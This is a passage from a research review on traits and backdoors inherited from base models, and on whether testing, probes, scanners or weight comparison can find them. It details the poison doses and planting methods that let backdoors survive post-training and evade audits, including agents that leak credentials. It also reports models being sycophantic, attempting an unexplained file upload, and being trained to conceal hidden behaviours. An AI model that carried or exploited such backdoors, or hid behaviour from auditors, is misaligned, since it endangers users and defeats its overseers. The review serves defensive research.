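Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how transfer to a student depends on the strength of a trait in its teacher. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards harmful behaviour at different strengths, trained students only on harmless outputs from these teachers, and tested the students on 100 harmful requests. The behaviour transferred from both teachers, but in different patterns, with a sharp threshold for Llama-2. A weak trait in the teacher may therefore leave no measurable trace in the student, even if a somewhat stronger one would.

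Subliminal learning depends on a shared starting point, so it gave no reason to expect transfer between CTGT's teacher and students, which had separate origins. Gorlla says the company will next distil a Chinese teacher into a model based on Qwen. That would still be a weak test if the teacher is DeepSeek, because Alibaba pretrained Qwen separately from DeepSeek's models. A stronger test would use a censored Qwen assistant to teach a model built on that assistant's own base.

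Even separate origins may not be a complete safeguard. Casademunt and colleagues found that training a Qwen3 model on DeepSeek's answers to ordinary chat questions lowered its honesty scores, although training on other answers to the same questions had raised them. They don't identify the cause, which could be something as simple as DeepSeek's style of answering.

### Models that share a base can have different weaknesses

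Sycophancy, the tendency to yield to a user who offers no new evidence, is harder to trace because it isn't tied to a list of sensitive topics. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks it through 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, starting early in pretraining.

Each test gave the model a short moral account, such as that of someone who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same answer to defend. The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Models often change a verdict without any pressure, so Huang and Cai defined capitulation as

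P(switch | opposing opinion) − P(switch | neutral remark).

The OLMo-3 7B base model had a capitulation score of 0.54, so the user's opinion made a switch far more likely even before post-training. The tendency had appeared late in pretraining, when the developers added data that resembled instructions and the score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. Apertus 8B, by contrast, scored only 0.10 until SFT raised it to 0.27. Across 29 of the models, post-training typically moved the score up or down by about 0.11.

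These averages suggest that sycophancy mostly comes from the base. But two models with the same average can give way on completely different questions. Huang and Cai therefore recorded how strongly pressure affected each model on each of 240 accounts, and asked which earlier checkpoint best predicted a released model's pattern. They began with a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then measured how much its pattern under pressure improved it:

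I = 1 − (error using both) / (error using unpressured answers alone).

A score of 0 means that the pattern under pressure added nothing, and 1 means that it removed all the remaining error.

For each of six released models, the model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The best sibling, a model trained from the same base by other developers or with another recipe, never scored above 0.44, and the base never scored above 0.15. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both started from Llama-3.1 8B, but on the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a switch from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's assistant.

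The base can therefore determine much of how sycophantic a model is on average without determining in which cases it will be sycophantic. Câmara's claim that fine-tuning leaves a model's decisive properties as the base set them fits the average much better than the individual cases. The individual cases may matter more to users, because a medical assistant that defers to them about drug doses is dangerous whatever its average, even if it corrects them about history.

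Some traits may have carried over from the base despite its low score, because the measure excludes whatever the base's unpressured answers already predict. The base's internal states also added some information that its behaviour did not show. The 240 accounts are short, in English and limited to two possible verdicts. Huang and Cai found a similar ranking on factual claims, but results could differ in long conversations.

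The kind of post-training also matters. Five versions of OLMo-3 7B were trained with RL directly from the base, without SFT or DPO, and for these the base scored between 0.33 and 0.94. In most of the other models, RL after DPO changed the pattern little. If this holds for larger models, Harvey's Tenet, which came from RL on a finished assistant, probably gives way on many of the same questions as Kimi K3. Cursor's Composer 2 went through further pretraining and SFT in addition to RL, so its pattern is less likely to be inherited.

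A developer that inherits a model can find these weaknesses by testing its own checkpoints. Huang and Cai compared Tülu 3 70B with other models by listing the 20 percent of questions on which each gave way most. The list from Tülu's own DPO checkpoint matched 90 percent of the released model's list, while a sibling model's list matched 50 percent and a random list would match 20 percent. Published tests of another company's model are therefore a poor substitute for testing one's own, even when both started from the same weights.

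## Do deliberately planted behaviours survive?

Anyone who asks a censored model about a censored topic can see the censorship. A backdoor is harder to notice because it activates only when the input contains its trigger. The model's supplier could plant one, as could an outsider who tampers with the supplier's data.

Ordinary training puts little pressure on such a behaviour. Let q be the share of a developer's training examples that contain the trigger. The average loss is

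L = (1 − q) · L_ordinary + q · L_triggered.

If the developer doesn't know the trigger, q is almost certainly zero and the second term vanishes. A model that misbehaves on every triggered input can then have exactly the same loss, or the same reward in RL, as one that never misbehaves.

Training can still damage a backdoor by accident. The network uses the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs, so an update that improves its coding may also weaken the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour. Researchers can't tell from the loss how much of the link will remain, so they have had to measure it.

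### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to behave well unless a particular cue appeared in the prompt. When the cue appeared, some models wrote code with security holes and others printed a hostile phrase. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with SFT, RL and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it.

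The backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers later trained those models to answer without the reasoning. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from tests without removing it. According to Zhan and colleagues, one model inserted slightly more security holes after RL, either by chance or because it had become more capable.

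The main limitation of that work, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, is that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. This is a fair test of what a malicious supplier could do, but it may be a poor test of what an outsider could do if they can only slip text into a web crawl.

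### Poison in the pretraining text

To study an outside attacker, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned. They planted one of four behaviours in each model: writing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, complying with harmful requests, or favouring a certain product or false fact. The last had no trigger, so it affected every user. Each model then went through SFT and DPO on clean data.

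Three of the four behaviours measurably survived post-training. Some models still responded with gibberish to up to 100 percent of prompts containing the trigger, and this backdoor persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

Compliance with harmful requests did not survive. The safety data paired similar requests with safe answers, which may have helped overwrite the backdoor. This can't be the whole explanation, because the post-training data also paired ordinary instructions with sensible answers, and the gibberish behaviour survived that. In the models that should have complied, the trigger still often caused incoherent text. The researchers suspect that models with so little pretraining could not produce a coherent harmful answer in the first place.

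A backdoor planted during SFT can be fragile too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that made a model comply with harmful requests until clean DPO on safety data deactivated it. The model's responses then had similar distributions with and without the trigger. Both failures involved a behaviour that safety training directly opposes, so they are weaker evidence that it would remove behaviours safety data doesn't cover, such as running a malicious command during a coding task.

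Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a behaviour barely changes as models and their training sets grow. An attacker therefore doesn't need to poison even 0.1 percent of a modern pretraining set, which would be an enormous amount of text. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more clean text. Models of every size learned to write gibberish in response to a trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough.

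Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. A fixed rate of 0.1 percent would have required 260 million tokens. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant while the amount of clean text grew more than twentyfold.

It is less clear whether so small a dose would survive post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this. Another of their backdoors, which switched a model's output from English to German, slowly weakened with further pretraining on clean text. As a rough guide, one million poisoned tokens had a clear effect after SFT and DPO in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiments, but 100,000 did not. A dose of 420,000 falls between the two.

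### Backdoors that appear only after the developer's own training

The newest pretraining experiment tests agents that run commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 percent poisoned. They then used clean SFT, DPO and RL to train each model into an agent. To measure the backdoor, they gave each agent 32 tries per triggered prompt and counted the prompts on which it issued the malicious command at least once.

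For the 4-billion-parameter agent, the chance of the behaviour appearing at least once in 32 tries was 92.7 percent with one kind of trigger and 10.5 percent with another. If every prompt is equally susceptible, the pass@k formula puts the chance in a single try at only about 8 percent and 0.35 percent respectively, though a deployed agent gets many tries.

The backdoor had little effect in the raw base model, which had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. It emerged when clean SFT taught the model that format. With the more effective trigger, the rate was 92.0 percent after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after RL. A developer who tested an inherited base model and found nothing could therefore activate the backdoor through their own harmless training.

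Survival increased with size, from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the next and 92.7 percent in the largest. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents*, although Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that repeats a private prompt. The largest agent Hu and colleagues tested is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2.5, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. They also used only fixed commands, which are easier to memorise than a subtle flaw adapted to each program the agent edits.

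Smaller doses had much weaker effects. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent of the data, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts containing the less effective trigger, compared with 0.8 percent when there was 20 times as much poison. More poison should not make a backdoor weaker, so the difference is probably noise between single training runs.

### What normal development does to a backdoored model

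A malicious supplier has a simpler task than an outsider because it can plant a backdoor directly in the weights it releases. The closest experiment to this case is an October 2026 study that cites Cursor's Composer 2 as an example of the kind of development it imitates. In that study, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made an agent issue a command that would send secret credentials to an attacker.

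The researchers then trained each model as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 SFT updates on successful coding sessions and 150 RL steps on real software problems. The sessions used to plant the backdoor, train the agent and test it came from different tasks. The table shows how often the backdoor appeared in 100 triggered test cases, and how many of 300 tasks the agent solved on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues.

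| | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor appears: as received | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After SFT | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| After SFT and RL | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Tasks solved: clean original | 0% | 0% | 33.7% |
| Backdoored model, as received | 2.7% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
| After SFT | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| After SFT and RL | 6.7% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and RL left the remainder almost unchanged. The backdoor rate moved from 7 to 8 percent during RL, a difference of one test case. In a harder test, where the trigger came early in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent. That rise could also be chance, and the researchers leave open whether it would happen again.

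Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, saw the same persistence in agents that use tools or browse the web. RL that rewarded task success improved the agents' performance without removing the backdoor. This is expected if the trigger never appears during RL.

The size of the RL run may also matter. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, RL used a twentieth as many updates as SFT and at most a hundredth of its learning rate, so it probably changed the weights far less. A longer run or a higher learning rate might erode more of the backdoor by accident. Cursor's RL run was much larger, so these results can't show how much of a backdoor would have survived it.

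The effect of more SFT depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same coding sessions reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20 to 17 percent. The researchers then continued from a checkpoint near the end of that run, using 4,871 sessions the model had not seen, and after 3,100 more updates the rate was 2 percent. Besides being new, these sessions were failed attempts at their tasks, so novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. The researchers did not establish whether the model kept its coding ability.

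The 30-billion-parameter results need particular caution because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. The clean original solved 101 of the 300 tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 20, and the developer's training made it slightly worse. A real supplier would probably not release such a weak coding model, and a real developer would probably not deploy one that got worse with training. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive these kinds of training, but survival rates may differ in a model that trains normally. They may also be higher in a deliberate attack, because a determined supplier can make a backdoor more likely to survive.

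### How much risk is left at 2 percent

In the harder test, the 7-billion-parameter agent still issued the malicious command in 2 of 100 triggered cases after SFT and RL. If each triggered input has an independent 2 percent chance of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one activation in 100 triggered inputs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. It passes 50 percent at 35 inputs. Since one activation may be enough to leak a password, cutting the rate from 100 to 2 percent gives much less protection than the fiftyfold reduction suggests.

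Independence is a strong assumption here. Zhan and colleagues tried each input once and had the model choose its most likely token at every step. The 2 percent is therefore the share of inputs that activated the backdoor. An input that failed once would normally fail again, so the calculation applies only to 100 varied inputs.

Two cases out of 100 also leave the true rate uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.24 to 7.0 percent. The chance of at least one case in 100 inputs could therefore be from 21 percent to nearly 100 percent. Even zero cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of 3 percent.

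All these figures are for cases where the trigger is present. None of the 100 untriggered test cases activated the backdoor at any point the researchers checked during RL, so the risk to a particular user depends mainly on whether an attacker can get the trigger into the agent's input.

### Has anyone found one in a released model?

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, so the experiments show what could survive in an inherited model but don't measure how common backdoors are. In July 2026, Albergotti wrote that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

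In October 2026, the security news site SecurityWeek reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one (*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, Arghire, 2026). When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable. This resembles the conditional behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*, but the difference alone can't show whether someone planted it or the model picked up an association from its training data.

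The other report came from the Canadian AI company Cohere and concerned Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another open-weight model from Alibaba. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) describes Cohere as a rival. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then inspected the machine and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt.

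Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. It occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced an ordinary detection rule. That re-run is weak evidence against a backdoor, because the planted backdoors that survived SFT also failed to appear in most triggered cases. But nobody has identified a trigger, and without one there is little reason to think a backdoor more likely than an innocent explanation.

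*ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), an article from a Ukrainian technology site, gives one such explanation. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder, said Cohere's models had also picked up strange habits in training. Critics added that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour while investigating it, instead of measuring how often it arose unprompted.

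The security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), the destinations varied between replays. A backdoor built to steal data would more plausibly send it to one place that the attacker controls, so the variation favours a confused agent but doesn't rule out a backdoor. Accidental uploads could still leak a company's data. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads of the model, and developers who build on its weights may inherit the behaviour whatever its cause.

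## Can testing and internal inspection show what was inherited?

Cohere saw the upload attempt while testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on an unrelated task. A developer who looks for such behaviour on purpose may want to check for a known trait, search for traits nobody has described, or show that the model has no dangerous traits. A method that is excellent for confirming a suspected trait can be nearly useless for showing that a model has no dangerous ones.

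### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of the prompts a developer might draw. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, according to the statistical rule of three.

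That bound is useful for common faults but weak for rare ones. The behaviour Cohere saw occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and a test of 3,000 prompts would miss something that rare at least 97 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts without a fault. The prompts also have to be independent, which 3,000 rewordings of 50 questions would not be.

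The bound holds only for the kind of prompt the developer sampled. Clean results in English are weak evidence about behavior in Chinese, where Waight and colleagues found the strongest political slant. Sampling is far less effective at finding a backdoor, because the sample almost certainly doesn't contain the trigger. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000³, or about 3.4 quadrillion, different three-token triggers. A sample of 3,000 covers roughly one in a trillion of them, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 107 years. A trigger can also be longer, or can be a topic or writing style instead of a fixed string.

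The search is sometimes easier than this, because many backdoors also respond to parts of their trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored models on random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and anyone can test 150,000 single tokens. Other models needed more of the trigger, though, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

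Behavioural testing works much better when the developer can describe the trait. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that writes tests for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. In 88 percent of runs, its test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

### Searching for something nobody has described

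Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors find unknown traits. One team gives a model a hidden trait, and another team tries to discover it without knowing what it is. In the best-known game, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this objective.

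A human team can play a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents replay this one with chat access, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. A single agent won 13 percent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. A developer that inherits a model usually has no training data to search, so it would probably do worse. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

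*AuditBench* tests searching for hidden behaviours on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The team then trained all 56 not to admit the behaviour, using either SFT or KTO, which also trains directly against confessions.

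Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied pieces of raw text, and the suspect model continued them without the chat template.

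The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the suspect model had learned its behaviour. Across the tools, the auditor succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but only 22.2 percent on models trained with conversations and KTO. On the KTO models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer cannot know in advance which kind its inherited model resembles.

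Access to the network's internals helped the auditor less than one might expect. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a crosscoder but learns its features from a single model. It raised the auditor's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 on a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation. On another model, it found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong clue that the model was writing code to pass specific test cases. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Steering models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because steered models often produced false confessions.

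A stronger auditor than Haiku would probably use such clues better, but higher success rates on this benchmark wouldn't show that auditors can recognise a clean model. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, and the auditor knew that and always had to make guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is encouraging for overt sabotage, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment. And with only two benign models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

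### Why planted traits may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a trait by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples, and this can leave marks that a naturally acquired trait would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, who also corrected the crosscoder method, studied these marks in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in its middle-layer state at each of the first five tokens:

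δⱼ = mean [ hⱼ(after) − hⱼ(before) ].

The average change, δ, reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. In a model trained on number sequences to prefer cats, translating δ into tokens gave words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding δ to the model's states while it wrote a joke about a barista produced the phrase "a cozy cat coffee". Across 33 fine-tuned models, an AI agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

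The likely cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cats, the model can reduce its loss by representing cats whatever the text is about. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and on average the agent could no longer name even the general topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. An auditing tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may therefore be detecting traces of how researchers planted the trait.

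Traits that arise from a broad mix of pretraining and post-training data could be much harder to read this way. Casademunt and colleagues studied real political censorship rather than planted traits, but they already knew which topics to ask about. They therefore tested how well auditors can confirm and overcome a known trait, not how well they can discover an unknown one.

Natural traits could also be easier to find in one respect, since usually nobody has trained the model to hide them. Even in *AuditBench*, the auditor reliably found flattery and self-promotion by chatting with the model, because those behaviours appear in ordinary answers. The worrying case is a natural trait that is both diffuse and rare, and auditing games with planted traits provide little evidence about it.

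### Probes and scanners for backdoors

Probes can detect a planted behaviour very accurately as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an AUROC above 99 percent for linear probes on backdoored models. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger, so a developer could build one without knowing the trigger and run it as an alarm on a deployed model. Before deployment, however, the probe can reveal the backdoor only if one of the developer's prompts happens to trigger it.

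Researchers can examine a backdoor's mechanism in more detail when they know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears, and reports features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the switch, so a developer who disables the feature that best detects the trigger may leave the backdoor working.

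Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, looks for an unknown trigger. It makes use of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the chat-template marker that opens a user's turn, and lets it write under 510 different sampling settings. It then extracts strings that keep recurring and scores each candidate trigger x on a few ordinary prompts p:

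L(x) = mean over p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ].

A measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, H is mainly the uncertainty of the model's output, and D reflects how probable the model's normal answer remains. γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger tends to make all three terms low, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow range of unusual outputs. The scanner then adds the ten lowest-scoring candidates to other ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

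The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but its last step used one measure designed for fixed phrases and another that counts security flaws in code. A backdoor that did something else, such as revealing a password, might need its own measure. The method assumes that someone planted the backdoor through SFT, with a fixed trigger that the model will leak. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, which came from pretraining text and hardly appeared before SFT, could be much harder to detect.

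*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leak on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used short samples and did not run the whole scanner, but it suggests that topic triggers leak much less than fixed strings do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also says the scanner can miss some kinds of trigger, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

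A clean scan is still worth something. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model contains a fixed-phrase backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12 percent.

A scan that finds nothing doesn't change the chance that the model has a backdoor the scanner cannot detect. The developer can't tell from the result whether the model is clean or has such a backdoor, because in the five models the scanner missed, its candidate triggers changed almost nothing, as in a clean model.

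### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

A developer who has a trusted earlier version of a model can examine what changed. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this for the case where a team receives a fine-tuned version of a model it trusts, along with a short brief saying what the fine-tuning should have changed. Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M many times on programming tasks. In some versions, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" made the model write code that contacted an address ending in "invalid" instead of the address ending in "test" that the task named.

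A script summarised each change in the weights on one page, without running any text through the models. In one of the page's two tables, it took the input vector eₜ of a token t that appears in normal answers, passed it through the last layer's feed-forward step f in both versions, and scored the difference against the vocabulary:

s = E · [ f_new(eₜ) − f_old(eₜ) ].

E has one row for each token, so a high score means that fine-tuning pushes the model towards that token wherever the model's state resembles eₜ. For a backdoored version, the row for "test" showed a strong push towards "invalid". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut made for comparison showed this push.

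GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read the page and the brief and decided whether the fine-tuning had done anything else that affected security. For comparison, it also read a page from a simple test that runs both versions on six ordinary tasks and lists the tokens that became more probable.

| Models flagged | From the weight summary | From comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers trained | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
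| Clean, all layers trained | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

Astra flagged 40 backdoored models from the weights and described the redirect correctly in all of them. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47 models, and when the brief permitted the redirect, it flagged one. Its verdicts therefore depended on the evidence and on what the team had asked for. However, a short script that looked for new words in addresses caught just as many backdoors, with more false alarms.

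The output comparison is perhaps the more useful result. None of its six tasks contained the trigger, yet the backdoored models gave "invalid" a higher probability than the trusted version did. Comparing probabilities can therefore expose a backdoor that ordinary testing would rarely have revealed, since the models nearly always wrote the correct address without the trigger. This works at least when the backdoor affects nearby predictions.

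Both methods had an easy target in one sense, because poisoned examples made up 4 to 22 percent of the fine-tuning data and Bulut had designed the weight summary around this type of redirect. When the poisoned share was 4 percent, Astra found 11 of 16 backdoors from the weights. It found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and only 2 of 16 harmful changes of kinds that another AI model had proposed. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

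Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to identify the trigger itself, which Bulut's page cannot show. Using a fixed rule, Khilar identified one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Attackers could defeat the rule by training models against it. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger token still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but a defender would not know where to look.

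### The missing reference model

Comparisons of this kind subtract an earlier version of a model from a later one, which removes whatever the two have in common, including any backdoor the later version inherited. Cursor can compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 to learn what its own training changed, but not what Moonshot or its training data put into K2.5.

Comparing the model with a base model from the same supplier would help if the problem arose in post-training. Minder and colleagues compared base models with chat models that had later received narrow training, and the agent could still identify the narrow training about as well as before. But if the poison was in the pretraining text, both versions would contain it, and the recipient of a whole model has no useful version from before pretraining to compare it with.

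Backdoors are much harder to detect without a reference model for comparison. In an earlier pilot that Bulut describes, a language model identified the backdoored model in all 17 pairs from the weights, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when it examined each one alone. The auditing model often detected the changed output but did not classify it as a backdoor without finding the trigger.

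Bulut also cites a study in which AI auditors could inspect and run single models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent of 114 models in which someone had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. It declared none of them clean, which seems sensible given the evidence it had.

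### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools might narrow these gaps, but cryptography sets a limit on what testing can achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first construction uses a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message, although anyone with the public key can check it. The backdoored model f* behaves like the original model f unless its input contains a valid signature:

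f*(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if x carries a valid signature; otherwise f(x).

A tester who found an input on which f* and f differ would have forged a signature. If forgery is computationally infeasible, as secure digital signatures require, no feasible number of tests will reveal the backdoor, yet the attacker can activate it at will. This result is much stronger than the trigger-counting argument because choosing prompts cleverly would not help either.

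The construction works in principle for any machine-learning model, but it hides the backdoor only from testers who look just at inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides a backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to particular learning methods that compute fixed random features of the input and then learn from those features. The attacker replaces the random numbers used to compute the features with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can distinguish the replacements from truly random numbers.

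Developers train language models differently, by adjusting the weights in every layer, so this second proof does not establish that a transformer can hide a backdoor from every inspection of its weights. It does show that access to weights and data is not enough in general to rule out a backdoor, and that a defender needs an argument specific to the model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, provides part of such an argument for attackers who can only mislabel training examples. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If training on examples labelled by V produces a working backdoor, the same training procedure has learned V from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could repeat it and obtain an approximate copy of the rule, h. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and activates wrongly on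 a share ε₀ of the others, then

P(h ≠ V) ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀).

A backdoor with error rates of 5 and 1 percent therefore allows a reconstruction that is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. An attacker would be unable to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule could be planted and reconstructed, but a cryptographically hard rule could not be planted or reconstructed.

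This result is less reassuring for a developer who inherits a model than the title suggests. The proof is about reconstructing the rule from labelled examples of triggers, which a developer who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have. It also excludes attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues had already built a cryptographic backdoor that way in 2024. Because the supplier controls the weights, it is the attacker with the best chance of hiding a backdoor.

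### What a developer may claim

After testing, a developer can make a precise claim about a specific behaviour. For example, it could report that the model never gave a dangerous drug dose in 3,000 independent requests drawn at random from those its customers send, so the rate on such requests is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. It should also state which languages and uses the requests covered.

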